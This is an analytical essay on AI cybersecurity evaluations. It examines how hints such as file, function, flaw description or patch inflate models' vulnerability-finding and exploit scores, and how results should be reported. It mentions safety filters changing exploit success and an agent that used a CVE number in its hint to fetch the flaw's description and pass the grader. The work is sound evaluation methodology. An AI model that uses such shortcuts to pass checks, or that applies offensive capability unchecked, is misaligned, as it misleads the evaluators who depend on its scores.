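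David and Gervais (2026) ran a larger test at University College London, reported in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*. They chose six flaws that public evidence linked to Mythos Preview, one each in OpenBSD, FreeBSD and Linux and three in the video software FFmpeg. Each model received the file or files containing the flaw and made three attempts per flaw. It could read and search the code but had no internet access. A second call to the model then checked each reported flaw. This automatic check sometimes confirmed a flaw other than the target and sometimes rejected a report that resembled the right one, so David and Gervais graded the reports by hand.

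GPT-5.5 found the target in 5 of 18 attempts, the model reported as Claude Opus 4.7 in 1 of 18, and Kimi K2 in none. GPT-5.5 succeeded in all three attempts at the FreeBSD flaw and two of three at one of the FFmpeg flaws. Claude's one success was also on the FreeBSD flaw. No model found the OpenBSD flaw, the Linux flaw or FFmpeg's H.264 flaw, even with the right file open.

In their methods section, David and Gervais list the model they call Claude Opus 4.7 under the identifier claude-opus-4-20250514, which names Claude Opus 4 and carries a date in May 2025. If the identifier is right, the Claude score comes from a much older model, and the gap between it and GPT-5.5 is weak evidence about current Claude models.

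David and Gervais removed CVE numbers, patches and descriptions of the flaws from the material they gave the models, but some hints remained. Their instructions listed types of error to look for, including "sentinel collisions", in which a real value happens to equal a marker that means "empty", as in the H.264 flaw. The list also mentioned "requeue" paths, and the Linux flaw is in code that requeues waiting programs. No model found either flaw, so these hints evidently did not help much.

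David and Gervais asked for at most one vulnerability per file, which probably also lowered the scores because a model that suspected several had to choose one. The three models submitted 53 candidates in 54 attempts, and most were plausible problems elsewhere in the right file. One was a real flaw from the set of six, but GPT-5.5 reported it in an attempt meant to find a different flaw in the same file. The graders counted that attempt as a failure and recorded the find separately. Some of the other candidates may also have been real flaws.

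Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports much better results from the file alone. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each found the FreeBSD flaw in three of three runs, as well as a flaw in how the cryptography library Botan decides which certificates to trust. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in three of three runs, and GPT-5.4 found it in none. Both models got only partial results on flaws in FFmpeg and another cryptography library, wolfSSL. With three runs per model, even the OpenBSD gap could be luck. If the models were equally good, a split that lopsided would occur about one time in ten.

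The FreeBSD prompt tells the model to focus on lines 1158 to 1215, where the flawed function is. Vidoc Security explains that no person supplied this location. The model under test first read the file and divided it into 42 parts, and a separate agent then examined each part. The full prompt that Vidoc Security published shows that the model's plan for dividing the file also already warned that an overlong credential would overflow the buffer in the flawed function.

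That warning is a large hint, but the model produced it, not the tester, so it counts as the system's own work. The tester did supply the file. The prompt also called the task a "CTF challenge", a contest where organizers plant flaws for players to find, and required the agent to rule out three possible attacks before reporting no flaws. This wording may well increase false alarms. Vidoc Security doesn't say how many flaws the agents reported in the other 41 parts, so its results show sensitivity but not the false-alarm rate.

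Each test gave the models the FreeBSD file, but the same models got different results. Opus 4.6 put the flaw first in none of Semgrep's eight runs but found it in all three of Vidoc Security's. Grading explains most of that difference, since Opus mentioned the right function in seven of Semgrep's runs and Vidoc accepted any number of findings. Grading does not explain the difference for GPT-5.4, which mentioned the right function in only two of Semgrep's runs but in all three of Vidoc's. For that model, Vidoc's method of dividing the file and examining every part seems to have provided much of the benefit of a location hint, which supports AISLE's argument about scaffolds.

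This approach is an expensive substitute if nobody knows which file to open. Vidoc Security estimates that scanning one file costs under $30. At $30 per file, scanning all 35,000 files in the FreeBSD kernel would cost about $1 million, not counting the work of checking the reports.

### Given the whole kernel

Fort used nano-analyzer, the simple scanner whose costs the previous section discussed, to answer the objection about searching. The scanner has a cheap model write a short security briefing for each file, then makes a second call to look for flaws and runs several rounds of review to discard false alarms. The reviewing model can search the rest of the code for a word or phrase, but it cannot run anything.

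Before scanning the kernel, Fort tested the scanner on the file with the known FreeBSD flaw, running each of six models three times on the flawed version and three times on the repaired one. The scanner found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs on the flawed version and wrongly reported it in 1 of 18 on the repaired version. For the three models that had also taken part in the single-function rerun, hits fell from nine of nine to six of nine, and false alarms from four of nine to one of nine. The reviewing stages therefore reduced false alarms, as Fort had said a scaffold would, but they also caused the scanner to miss the flaw in some runs.

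The false-alarm figure covers only reports related to the known flaw. If the scanner made other mistaken reports about the repaired file, Fort still counted the run as correct. Fort also tried the scanner on 15 flaws that AISLE had found earlier in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library. The scanner reliably detected only a handful, and the published table includes the one it detected most reliably.

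Fort then ran the scanner over the whole kernel with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time. Nobody told the model which file or function to examine. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic review. Fort ranked them by the scanner's confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants. Some were real bugs, though Fort does not say how many.

A heading in the post says FreeBSD confirmed two bugs in the subsystem that contains the Mythos flaw, but according to the text, the maintainer had confirmed only the first. AISLE also reported a memory error about 26 years old, which FreeBSD's security team was still investigating. These are genuine discoveries and better evidence of what cheap models can find unaided than any replay of a known flaw, but they involve different flaws from the ones that started the dispute.

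The evidence on the Mythos flaw still comes from the single file. Fort reasons that scanning any directory that contains the file would give the same result, because the scanner treats every file separately. That holds for detection, but a person also has to read the findings. Fort does not report where the flaw would have ranked among hundreds of them, and a reviewer who stopped after 40 might never have reached it.

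Some hints also remained in the scanner's prompts. Fort wrote the prompts after the FreeBSD flaw found by Mythos Preview was public, and tuned them to memory errors in C and C++, the same type of flaw. *Are Mythos’ Cyber Capabilities Overstated?* describes the prompt as a checklist of programming mistakes and says that the FreeBSD flaw matches the second item. Its author also notes that AISLE never claimed to have found the OpenBSD flaw again with the scanner. A general checklist, which a real auditor would use, is a much weaker hint than a location, but it favours flaws that fit a familiar pattern.

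In a comment on *Are Mythos’ Cyber Capabilities Overstated?*, Fort replied that its author was confusing "toy experiments with tiny models" with the performance of AISLE's actual product, and pointed to flaws the product had found in the data-transfer tool curl. That may be a good defence of the product, but in making it Fort also concedes that the small-model tests were never meant to support the conclusion many readers drew from them.

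### The tests side by side

None of the outside groups tested Mythos Preview. Nobody knows how it would have scored on David and Gervais's six files, or how many false alarms it would have raised on the repaired FreeBSD function. The table therefore compares what each group did and does not rank the models. Its rows are ordered from the most help given to the model to the least.

| Study | Information given | Models | Runs | Result |
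|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, first test | Function and context, plus a wraparound cue for OpenBSD | Eight, mostly small or cheap | One per model and flaw | FreeBSD: 8 of 8. OpenBSD: one in full, one in part |
| Fort, rerun | FreeBSD function, flawed or repaired | Six with complete results | Three per model and version | Alarms in 18 of 18 flawed and 12 of 18 repaired |
| Semgrep, function | Function | Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, among five | Eight per model and flaw | FreeBSD, part of mechanism: 8 of 8 for both. OpenBSD, all three elements: 1 of 8 and 0 of 8 |
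| Semgrep, file | File | Same | Eight per model and flaw | FreeBSD, part of mechanism: 0 of 8 and 2 of 8. OpenBSD, all three elements: 0 of 8 for both |
| David and Gervais | File and a list of error types | GPT-5.5, a Claude Opus model, Kimi K2 | Three per model on each of six flaws | 5 of 18, 1 of 18, 0 of 18 |
| Vidoc Security | File, which the model divided into parts | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | Three per model and case | FreeBSD: 3 of 3 for both. OpenBSD: 3 of 3 and 0 of 3 |
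| Fort, scanner on one file | File and prompts tuned to memory errors | Six | Three per model and version | Flaw reported in 13 of 18 flawed and 1 of 18 repaired |
| Fort, scanner on the kernel | Whole kernel and the same prompts | GPT-5.4-nano | One scan | Hundreds of findings, 30 to 40 reviewed, some new bugs |
| Carlini and colleagues | Whole project, with files ranked by the model | Mythos Preview | About 1,000 for OpenBSD | Both flaws, and several dozen other findings in OpenBSD |

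## State the claim and record what the model is told

People who argued over the FreeBSD flaw often compared results that testers had obtained under different conditions. A tester can make those conditions hard to miss by writing out the claim in full before the first run:

*Model M, given information I and budget B, does task T.*

In Fort's first test, M is each of eight models, I is the flawed function plus a note on where its input comes from, B is one reply without tools, and T is assessing the function for vulnerabilities. In Anthropic's search, M is Mythos Preview, I is the kernel's source code, B is several hours of work, and T is finding a vulnerability. These are different claims, although a headline could shorten both to "the model found the flaw".

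The budget covers time, money, tools, steps and attempts. Attempts matter because testers often count a task as solved if any one of several runs succeeds. A model that succeeds in one run out of five on each task would solve about 83% of tasks if given eight independent runs at each. Counting any success suits an attacker who can check every attempt by machine, but not a reviewer who would have to read all eight answers.

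Writing the claim first also keeps the tester from choosing T after seeing the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers preregistration best practice. In its version, evaluators approve both the experiments and a draft report of the results before they start setting up the model.

### Would a real user have this information?

The next step is to decide whom the test stands in for, and what that person would know.

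An attacker who has read a published advisory knows which product has a flaw and roughly what the flaw is. In *CVE-Bench*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) imitate this attacker by giving the model the official public description of a flaw in a web application. In one such description, a WordPress plugin lacks a permission check on "multiple functions" in every version up to 2.7.0, so outsiders can add, change or delete data. The description doesn't name the functions. If the software is open source, the attacker can usually read the patch as well, so the tester may reasonably supply it. People can already earn money by writing exploits for patched flaws. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) note that Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of a flaw in the deployed version of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, even if a patch is already out.

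A developer with a crash report often knows more about where the flaw is. Google's OSS-Fuzz service feeds random inputs to open-source programs and sends developers the ones that cause a crash. Running such an input again produces a stack trace, which lists the functions active when the program crashed, with their files and line numbers. Someone testing whether a model can help this developer should give it the trace but not the eventual repair, which would be leakage because the developer hasn't written it yet.

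A reviewer with only the code has the repository and its history up to the day of the review. The reviewer may look for a particular kind of mistake, but doesn't know which function is flawed, or whether any is. Giving a model the function's name is therefore leakage in a test of the reviewer's job, but not in a test of the developer's job, because the developer would normally know the name.

Two benchmarks published in May 2026 differ on what is realistic. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, withhold the patch by default "to simulate realistic exploitation conditions". Lee and Brumley include it because they are imitating an attacker who strikes after the patch is released. Both choices are defensible, since both kinds of attacker exist. But ExploitGym also supplies an input that triggers each flaw, and Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *CyberGym* that public reports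 often contain only text. ExploitGym therefore gives the model something closer to what a developer with a crash report would have than to what an attacker could get from an advisory.

### A ladder of information

The table lists the possible hints in a security task, roughly in order of how much of the answer they give away. A success with a hint lower in the table supports a narrower claim, because the model was told more.

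| Given to the model | Claim that a success supports | Who would have this |
|---|---|---|
| The repository only | The model can find a flaw in a project of this size | A reviewer auditing the code |
| The class of flaw | The model can find flaws of a named type | A reviewer checking for one kind of mistake |
| The file | The model can find a flaw in a file that someone has picked out | A reviewer assigned to a risky file |
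| The function | The model can recognise a flaw in code that someone has singled out | A developer with a stack trace |
| A description of the flaw | The model can reproduce or exploit a reported flaw | An attacker or defender with an advisory |
| The repair | The model can work back from a patch to a crash or an attack | An attacker whose targets have not yet updated |

A success usually supports the claims in lower rows of the table but not those in higher rows. A model that finds a flaw when given only the repository could presumably also recognise it in the isolated function, unless the function lacks necessary context. Even the top row's setup leaks some information if the tester chose the project because it has a known flaw.

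The order of the rows is not fixed. CyberGym defines its own four levels. At level 0, the model gets only the code. Level 1, the standard setting, adds a text description, level 2 adds the stack trace, and level 3 adds the patch and the repaired code. CyberGym gives the description before the exact location, but a tester who isolates a function gives the exact location and may not describe the mistake. Listing what the model received is therefore safer than reporting a level.

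Descriptions also vary in how much they reveal. For CyberGym, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite the message accompanying each patch into a description, and dropped flaws whose message had too little information about the approximate location or the cause. The benchmark's standard scores therefore apply to flaws with informative descriptions. An attacker working from a vague advisory might have less success with the same model.

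### What current benchmarks give the model

Epoch AI describes about fifteen cyber benchmarks in an appendix to its analysis of Mythos Preview. The table covers six of them and adds details from the benchmarks' own papers. Of these six, Cybench consists of puzzles from capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into a system to retrieve a secret string. SCONE-bench consists of smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that can hold and transfer money.

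| Benchmark, usual setting | Given to the model | Task | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | Source code, compiled program, description of the flaw, and an input that triggers it | Run unauthorised code by means of that flaw, with standard defences off | One attempt, two hours |
| ExploitBench | Source code, bug number, description and patch | Get as far as possible through 16 steps towards running code, with defences on | Best of three runs, 300 turns each |
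| Cybench, unguided | Task description and the puzzle's starter files | Retrieve the secret string | One attempt of 15 steps in the original paper; varies since |
| SCONE-bench | Source code and balances of a contract that someone has already robbed | Steal simulated funds | Best of eight runs, 60 minutes each |
| CyberGym, level 1 | Source code and description of the flaw | Write an input that crashes the unrepaired program but not the repaired one | One attempt |
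| CVE-Bench, as OpenAI runs it | A running web application, with no source code or description | Achieve any one of eight kinds of attack | Average of single attempts, on 34 of the 40 tasks |

Epoch AI's appendix mentions only a description for ExploitGym and ExploitBench, but the papers also mention the triggering input and the patch, which are much larger hints. Lee and Brumley acknowledge that with the patch in the prompt, finding the faulty lines "reduces to reading the patch". All nine models they tested reached the flawed code on at least 38 of the 41 bugs, and they treat that step as a floor rather than a result.

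Three of the six benchmarks describe the flaw to the model. The other three still narrow the search, because the tester has picked a target known to be vulnerable. In one Cybench puzzle, for example, the model receives eight files, two of which contain the flaws it needs. For SCONE-bench, Xiao, Killian and colleagues used a panel of three models to identify which contracts contained each flaw. They warn that the results cannot show whether such attacks would be profitable, since a thief would also spend money searching sound contracts. OpenAI's version of CVE-Bench comes closest of the six to testing discovery, although each application in it has a critical flaw.

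These settings affect how Mythos Preview's scores can be interpreted. Epoch AI attributes much of the model's lead to four sets of tests, including ExploitGym and ExploitBench. On those two, the lead is in turning a known flaw into an attack. Epoch AI found no benchmark for discovering flaws in source code on which the best models still had much room to improve. The closest was an internal Anthropic test in which the model has to find flaws before exploiting them. Mythos Preview caused a crash in 76.7% of its tasks, compared with 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.8.

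Conditions can also get lost when someone combines scores. Epoch AI describes SCONE-bench as having 405 contracts and takes most of its results from a chart of success rates on all of them. It gives Mythos Preview 100% because *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) states that the model exploited every vulnerability tested. That statement refers to an updated version with 12 exploits, so Epoch AI appears to list a score out of 12 alongside scores out of 405.

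### Why testers give hints on purpose

A deliberate hint can isolate one stage of the work. If the model is given an input that triggers the flaw, its failure to build an exploit can't be due to a failure to find the flaw. This kind of test is also useful to defenders, who often want to know how serious a reported flaw is.

The tester must then check that the model used the flaw it was given. Mythos Preview captured the secret string in 226 ExploitGym tasks, but in 69 of them it used a different flaw. Wang and colleagues count only the other 157 as successes, which is right for the claim "can exploit the flaw it is given". The 69 would count towards the claim "can gain control of this program", and they are also some evidence that the model can find flaws nobody has pointed out.

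Hints are also useful when every unaided score is close to zero. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models, and without guidance none of them solved a puzzle that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. Zeros cannot show which model is closest to succeeding, so the researchers divided each puzzle into subtasks with their own questions and answers. They reported the share of subtasks each model solved, as well as whether it solved the final one.

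The questions contained hints. In the puzzle with eight files, the second question asked which file contained a certain vulnerability, and GPT-4o got it wrong. The third question named that file and asked which operator in it was vulnerable. GPT-4o answered this and the remaining two questions correctly, so it received credit for the whole puzzle in guided mode. Guided runs could also be longer, with up to five steps per subtask, compared with 15 in total for an unguided run.

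In 2024, Google DeepMind used a finer scale, measuring in bits how much help a human expert had to give a model. This can distinguish a model that needs one small hint from one that needs the whole solution, even if both fail without help.

Some newer tests measure partial progress without helping the model. ExploitBench automatically checks 16 separate abilities, from reaching the flawed line to running the attacker's code, so a run that fails at the end still earns credit. According to Epoch AI, the UK government's AI Security Institute also counts the steps a model completes in simulated network attacks. Lee and Brumley coach the models in some runs, for example by urging a model that stops early to continue, but they report those runs separately. Cybench is now too easy for the best models, but researchers still use it in varying forms. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of the cost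 of security agents, describes a "hard" version with 39 of the puzzles, three submissions per puzzle and an average over three runs.

A third reason for giving hints is to estimate an upper bound on a model's ability before making a safety decision. If the model can't exploit flaws even with a description, a triggering input and the defences switched off, it probably can't find and exploit them without that help. This gives some reassurance to a developer deciding whether to release it. A high score is less informative because it shows that the model could help an attacker who has the same information, but not what the model could do without the hints.

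The bound holds only if the test otherwise elicits the model's full ability. Wang and colleagues extended ExploitGym's two-hour limit to six hours for two models. Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours. Safeguards also affect the result. GPT-5.5 solved 120 tasks with OpenAI's default safety filters off, but made no progress towards any exploit with them on.

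Extra help can even lower a score. With coaching, Gemini 3.1 Pro triggered 11 ExploitBench bugs, down from 23. Failures in the connection to the model roughly tripled in the coached runs, which may explain part of the drop. A tester who wants an upper bound should therefore run more than one setting and take the best result.

### What to publish

A reader can reconstruct the claim only if the tester publishes the following:

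- Every prompt in full, including instructions stored in files. Cheng and colleagues write that all models in ExploitGym ran with identical prompts, but according to Wang and colleagues, Mythos Preview had an additional instruction file. Readers need the text of that file to judge whether it helped.
- The files and tools the model received, and anything the tester removed. Deleting the rest of a repository is a location hint even if the prompt names no file.
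- How the tester chose the targets, and whether every target had a known flaw.
- The number of attempts and the rule for combining them, together with the number of tasks in the denominator. Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 17.5% of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Epoch AI's rescaled figure is about 27%, because it assumes that only 65% of the flaws are exploitable.
- The limits on time, steps and money, and whether safeguards were on.
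- Everything a person did, from rewriting prompts after early runs to grading the answers. Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview trials in ExploitGym, and a Claude model was the only judge of whether each exploit used the intended flaw. In a check against human graders, that judge was right in 56 of 58 cases, and both mistakes were in the tested model's favour.

The choice of limit can favour some models. Lee and Brumley cap the number of turns (one round of thinking and one use of a tool) because a time limit penalises models whose provider is slow. They cite as evidence an eightfold spread in turns between models under ExploitGym's two-hour limit, but the model with the fewest turns, Claude Opus 4.7, often stopped early after deciding that a flaw was unexploitable. In calls per minute, the ExploitGym models differ by a factor of about 2.6, which is still enough to matter, so a tester should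 report both time and turns.

Existing guidance covers much of this list. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) offers a checklist for tests of AI agents. Its central condition is that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Whether a location hint breaks this condition depends on what that ability is, so testers need to state their claim before they can apply the checklist. The checklist also includes isolating agents from the correct answers. When Zhu and colleagues applied it to ten popular benchmarks, they found problems with the tasks in seven and shortcomings in the reporting of all ten.

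US government guidance is still developing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026, with a section on analysing and reporting results, and invited comments until the end of March. The International Network's guide, published in July, builds on that draft. It calls for full logs, including everything the model received, and a record of the model version, settings, prompt templates and scoring rules. Those records would include any hint in the prompt, but not the tester's reason for choosing a particular file or what a person did before the first run. The guide also does not cover how to interpret results, and it refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of testing agents, so anyone testing a security agent has to add those parts.

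Recording the test conditions in full is not enough if the sentence stating the main result leaves them out. Zhu and colleagues write in their abstract that the best agents in CVE-Bench could exploit up to 13% of the vulnerabilities. They explain only later that the agents were given a description of the flaw and five attempts. Lee and Brumley repeat the 13% without either condition. *CyberEvolver* (2026) is better in this respect because it gives the setting beside most scores in its table of published CVE-Bench results and warns that the table is not a controlled leaderboard.

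Reports of the AISLE result also left out its condition. In the essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie wrote that AISLE had replicated many of Anthropic's anecdotes with smaller, cheaper public models. That sentence includes M but omits I and B, and it changes T from assessing a function to repeating what Mythos Preview did. The omission matters because they use the result as a reason to doubt how much of an advance the new models are. Epoch AI was more accurate in writing that small models could "recognize" several of the flaws, but it also left out that AISLE had supplied the code. An accurate version would be three words shorter than the sentence in the essay: "When AISLE gave eight public models the flawed FreeBSD function, all of them recognised the flaw."

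## Run the same tasks with and without the hint

To measure how much a hint helps, a tester needs more than a record of what the model was told. The tester can run every task twice, once with the hint and once without it. The model, its tools, its budget, the grader and the rest of the prompt stay the same, so any difference between the two scores comes from the hint or from luck. Semgrep's comparison of whole files with isolated functions followed this design.

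The effect of the hint is then a subtraction:

effect = informed success rate − blind success rate

Both runs have to use the same tasks because flaws vary in difficulty. If a tester gave the hint for one set of flaws and withheld it for another, the first set might be easier.

### Twenty-one logic bugs

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) is a good example. It concerns bugs in which a program breaks one of the rules, or invariants, it is supposed to follow. For example, a compression program should unpack a file to exactly what went in. Such bugs may not crash the program, and programmers often leave the rules unwritten.

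*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the unrepaired source code for 21 bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026. Nine were in the database SQLite, eight in the image library image-png, and four in the compression programs zstd and Brotli. In the informed runs, the researchers also gave the model the rule that the code broke, while in the blind runs it had to infer the rule from the code. The hint did not give the flaw's location, and naming the flawed function might have had a larger or smaller effect.

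The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, and the researchers scored them only after the run ended. A bug counted as found if an input made the patched and unpatched programs behave differently. This rule gave no credit for false alarms but could still credit a lucky input. The researchers assumed that successful inputs reflected correct reasoning. They ran each method three times on each bug and counted the bug as found if any run succeeded.

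The study compared four methods. In agentic code review, the model reads the code and tests for bugs it suspects. In an informal correctness proof, it tries to argue that a rule always holds for the code, and a step that fails may reveal a bug. Fuzzing runs the program on many generated inputs. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown and calculates which values would make the program follow a particular path.

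| Method | Blind | Informed | Effect of the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 | 43 points |
| Informal proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 | 62 points |
| Fuzzing | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 | 5 points |
| Symbolic execution, confirmed by the engine | 0 of 21 | 2 of 21 | 10 points |

In the informed symbolic-execution runs, the model found 13 bugs by reading the source code, but the symbolic-execution engine confirmed only two of them. Antipov (2026), in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*, credits symbolic execution with all 13, which makes it look much better than fuzzing. But most of that success came from the model reading the code, and code review alone found 20 bugs.

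The hint reversed the order of the two best methods. Code review led proofs 11 to 8 in the blind runs but trailed 20 to 21 in the informed ones. A developer who saw only the informed scores might choose proofs, then find fewer bugs in code where nobody has written down the rules. The order probably changed because a proof needs a statement to prove. A model that guesses the wrong rule may prove it correctly and still miss the bug, whereas a reviewer can notice odd code before knowing which rule it breaks.

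Neither lead is statistically solid. Even if code review found all eight bugs that proofs found, plus three more, two equally good methods would produce a split that lopsided by chance one time in four. But the hint clearly helped proofs at least as much as it helped code review, so scores with the hint don't reliably show which method works best without it.

According to Antipov, the various models and methods also found 316 bugs in the old versions of these programs that the researchers were not looking for, of which 189 were already known or fixed. None of the 316 counted towards the 21. Part of the hint's effect was therefore to identify which of many real bugs the tester had in mind, and that is of no use to a developer who would be glad to learn of any of them.

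The researchers also ran blind code review with nine models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found five, Mythos 5 found 11, Opus 5.5 found 13 and Mythos 5.2 found 15. The hint could raise Mythos 5.2's score by at most six bugs, or 29 percentage points. As models improve, the measured effect of a hint can shrink just because they find more of the bugs without it.

Some of these bugs had been public for years, so the researchers checked for contamination by asking each model about all 21 without showing it the code. Newer models recalled some of them. A model that recalls a bug has part of the answer even in the blind run, so contamination makes the measured benefit of a hint smaller than it would be on new code. Contamination may also account for some of the rise from one to 15.

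### What 21 tasks can establish

A paired sign test can show whether the gain in code review might be luck. It counts only the bugs on which the blind and informed results differ. If the hint made no difference, each of these bugs would be as likely to favour the blind runs as the informed ones.

The published totals do not show which bugs had different results with and without the hint. However, the informed runs missed only one bug, so at most one bug found in the blind runs can have been missed in the informed runs.

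| | Found only when informed | Found only when blind | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every blind success was also an informed success | 9 | 0 | 2 × 1/2⁹ = 0.004 |
| One blind success was not | 10 | 1 | 2 × 12/2¹¹ = 0.012 |

The 12 in the second row is the number of ways to get at most one head in 11 tosses. Luck is an unlikely explanation in either case, but the size of the effect is much less certain. A rough 95% interval around the 43 points is about 20 to 65.

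The calculation treats the bugs as independent, but 17 of the 21 come from two projects. If the hint helped in SQLite for a reason specific to that project, its nine bugs would count as little more than one observation. A very cautious analyst could treat each of the four projects as a single observation, but the smallest possible p-value would then be 0.125.

A tester can use the same arithmetic to choose how many tasks to run. If the hint changes the outcome on five tasks, all in its favour, the p-value is 0.06, and with six it is 0.03. A tester who expects the hint to change the outcome on one task in five therefore needs at least 30 tasks, and preferably many more.

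Repeating each task only a few times gives weak evidence about the model's true success rate. Three successes in three runs don't establish a reliable ability, because a model with a true success rate of 37% would manage that about one time in 20 (0.37³ is 0.05). Similarly, three failures in three runs are compatible with a true rate of 63%. If a model fails a task in all three runs without the hint and succeeds in all three with it, the p-value is 0.1. The same pattern with four runs of each kind gives 0.03.

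Extra runs of the same task are therefore worth paying for when the claim concerns one particular flaw, such as the one in FreeBSD. For a claim about the average effect of a hint, new tasks are usually a better use of the money.

### Benchmarks with several levels of information

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 with and without the CVE descriptions of known flaws. GPT-4 exploited most of the flaws with the descriptions and few without them. Several later benchmarks include the same comparison in their design.

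**CVE-Bench.** Zhu and colleagues ran three agents, all based on GPT-4o, five times on each of 40 web applications in both the zero-day setting and the one-day setting, which supplies a description of the vulnerability. The paper's introduction gives the best agents' success rate as 13% with the description, but its results section gives 13% without it and 25% with it. *CyberEvolver* lists 8.0% and 10.0% for the zero-day setting and 7.0% and 12.5% for the one-day setting, evidently for one attempt and for five. With five attempts, the description therefore added five solved tasks out of 40 by the results section's figures, or one by *CyberEvolver*'s.

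These figures don't strictly measure the effect of the hint, because each is the best score among three agents, and the best agent may differ between settings. When each agent is compared with itself, the description generally helped two of them, but the third, AutoGPT, did better over five attempts without it.

Zhu and colleagues read the logs and found that AutoGPT, when left to search for itself, sometimes exploited an easier flaw than the one in the description. In a payroll program, for example, the described flaw was in a page that handles payroll items, but AutoGPT got in through the login form. CVE-Bench gives credit for any of eight kinds of attack, whichever flaw the agent uses, so a description can steer an agent away from the easiest route. Anthropic's study counted only the chosen bug, so a hint could not have this effect there. The grading rule therefore affects how much a hint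 changes the score, and can even determine whether the score rises or falls.

Faults in the grading can affect scores more than the hint does. *CyberEvolver* estimates, from a later audit of CVE-Bench, that the best one-day result involving SQL injection (an attack that slips commands into a database query) fell from about 57.5% to 12.5% after repairs to the benchmark. That 45-point drop is far larger than any reported effect of the description.

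**BountyBench.** Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, used 40 flaws for which security researchers had earned rewards, in 25 real software systems. Each agent had up to three attempts at each flaw with each of four amounts of information:

- nothing about the flaw
- its class in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of types of weakness
- the class and the title of the original report
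- the whole report

For one flaw, the class was "Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key". The title also revealed that the bug let someone delete any organisation's project, so the agent knew roughly which operation to inspect.

The first three levels can be compared directly because their prompts differ only by one added sentence or phrase. At the highest level, the agent gets the whole report, but its task also changes from finding any flaw to exploiting the reported one, and it receives the script that will check its work. A custom agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet tested its exploit before submitting it in 20 of its 27 successes. The gap between the lowest and highest levels therefore reflects the changed task and the script as well as the report.

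Five of the eight agents show why it is better to subtract the two scores than to divide them.

| Agent | No information | Whole report | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI with o3-high | 12.5% | 47.5% | 35 points | 3.8 |
| Claude Code | 5.0% | 57.5% | 52.5 points | 11.5 |
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% | 62.5 points | 13.5 |
| Custom agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 40.0% | 37.5 points | 16 |
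| Custom agent with GPT-4.1 | 0% | 55.0% | 55 points | undefined |

Gemini has the highest calculable ratio, yet it gained only one task more than o3-high. Its blind score of 2.5% is one success out of 40, so a second success would have halved the ratio to 8 but reduced the difference only from 37.5 points to 35. The difference can also mislead, because a model that scores 90% blind can gain at most 10 points. Readers therefore need both scores as well as the difference.

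The ranking also changed. Codex CLI with o3-high ranked first of the eight agents without information but fourth with the whole report. Without information, it succeeded on five tasks and its nearest rivals on two, so the small counts make this weaker evidence of a reversal than it looks.

Zhang and colleagues measure the effect of revealing the class of weakness by the rewards for the flaws that agents found. Across the eight agents, these rewards totaled $9,700 when the agents had no information and $18,705 when they were told the class. The total rose for six agents and fell for two, though one large reward can greatly change an agent's total. If each flaw counts only once, even when several agents found it, the combined total rises from $5,825 to $8,830. Contamination probably explains little of the unaided total, because $7,920 of the $9,700 was for flaws disclosed after the training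 cutoff of the model that found them.

Zhang and colleagues point out that a developer could use more computing power instead of this hint. The list has fewer than 1,000 classes, so an agent could search for each in turn. Their runs with the class given cost about $3.30 per agent for each flaw, so searching one system for every class would cost roughly $3,300, not counting the work of checking the agent's reports.

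One of the titles included the flaw's CVE number, and Claude Code used the number to fetch a description from the website of curl, the program that contained the flaw. The grader then recorded a success. A tester who adds a hint should check what else the model can look up with it.

Wang and colleagues built CyberGym from 1,507 flaws in 188 projects. A single task changes the score by 2.5 percentage points in BountyBench but by less than 0.1 in CyberGym, so CyberGym can detect much smaller effects. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) notes that CyberGym's four levels differ only in the information they provide. The paper uses level 1, which it considers the most realistic because the higher levels leak parts of the solution.

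The change between levels can be simple. In the setup described in an appendix to *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026), the description of the flaw is a separate text file in the agent's workspace, so a tester could create a blind run by deleting that file and the lines in the instructions that mention it. The agent can submit as many inputs as it likes and learns whether each one crashes the vulnerable program, but it never sees the repaired program. If the grader still required an input that crashes the vulnerable program but not the repaired one, a blind agent that found a different real flaw would fail.

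Benchmarks also add hints in different orders. In the web tasks of *AgentCyberRange* (2026), the second level gives the agent the vulnerable web addresses, and the third adds the type of each flaw. BountyBench gives the type first. The order matters because a hint that is valuable on its own can add almost nothing once the model has another. To measure the separate effects of location and type, a tester has to run all four combinations: neither, location alone, type alone, and both.

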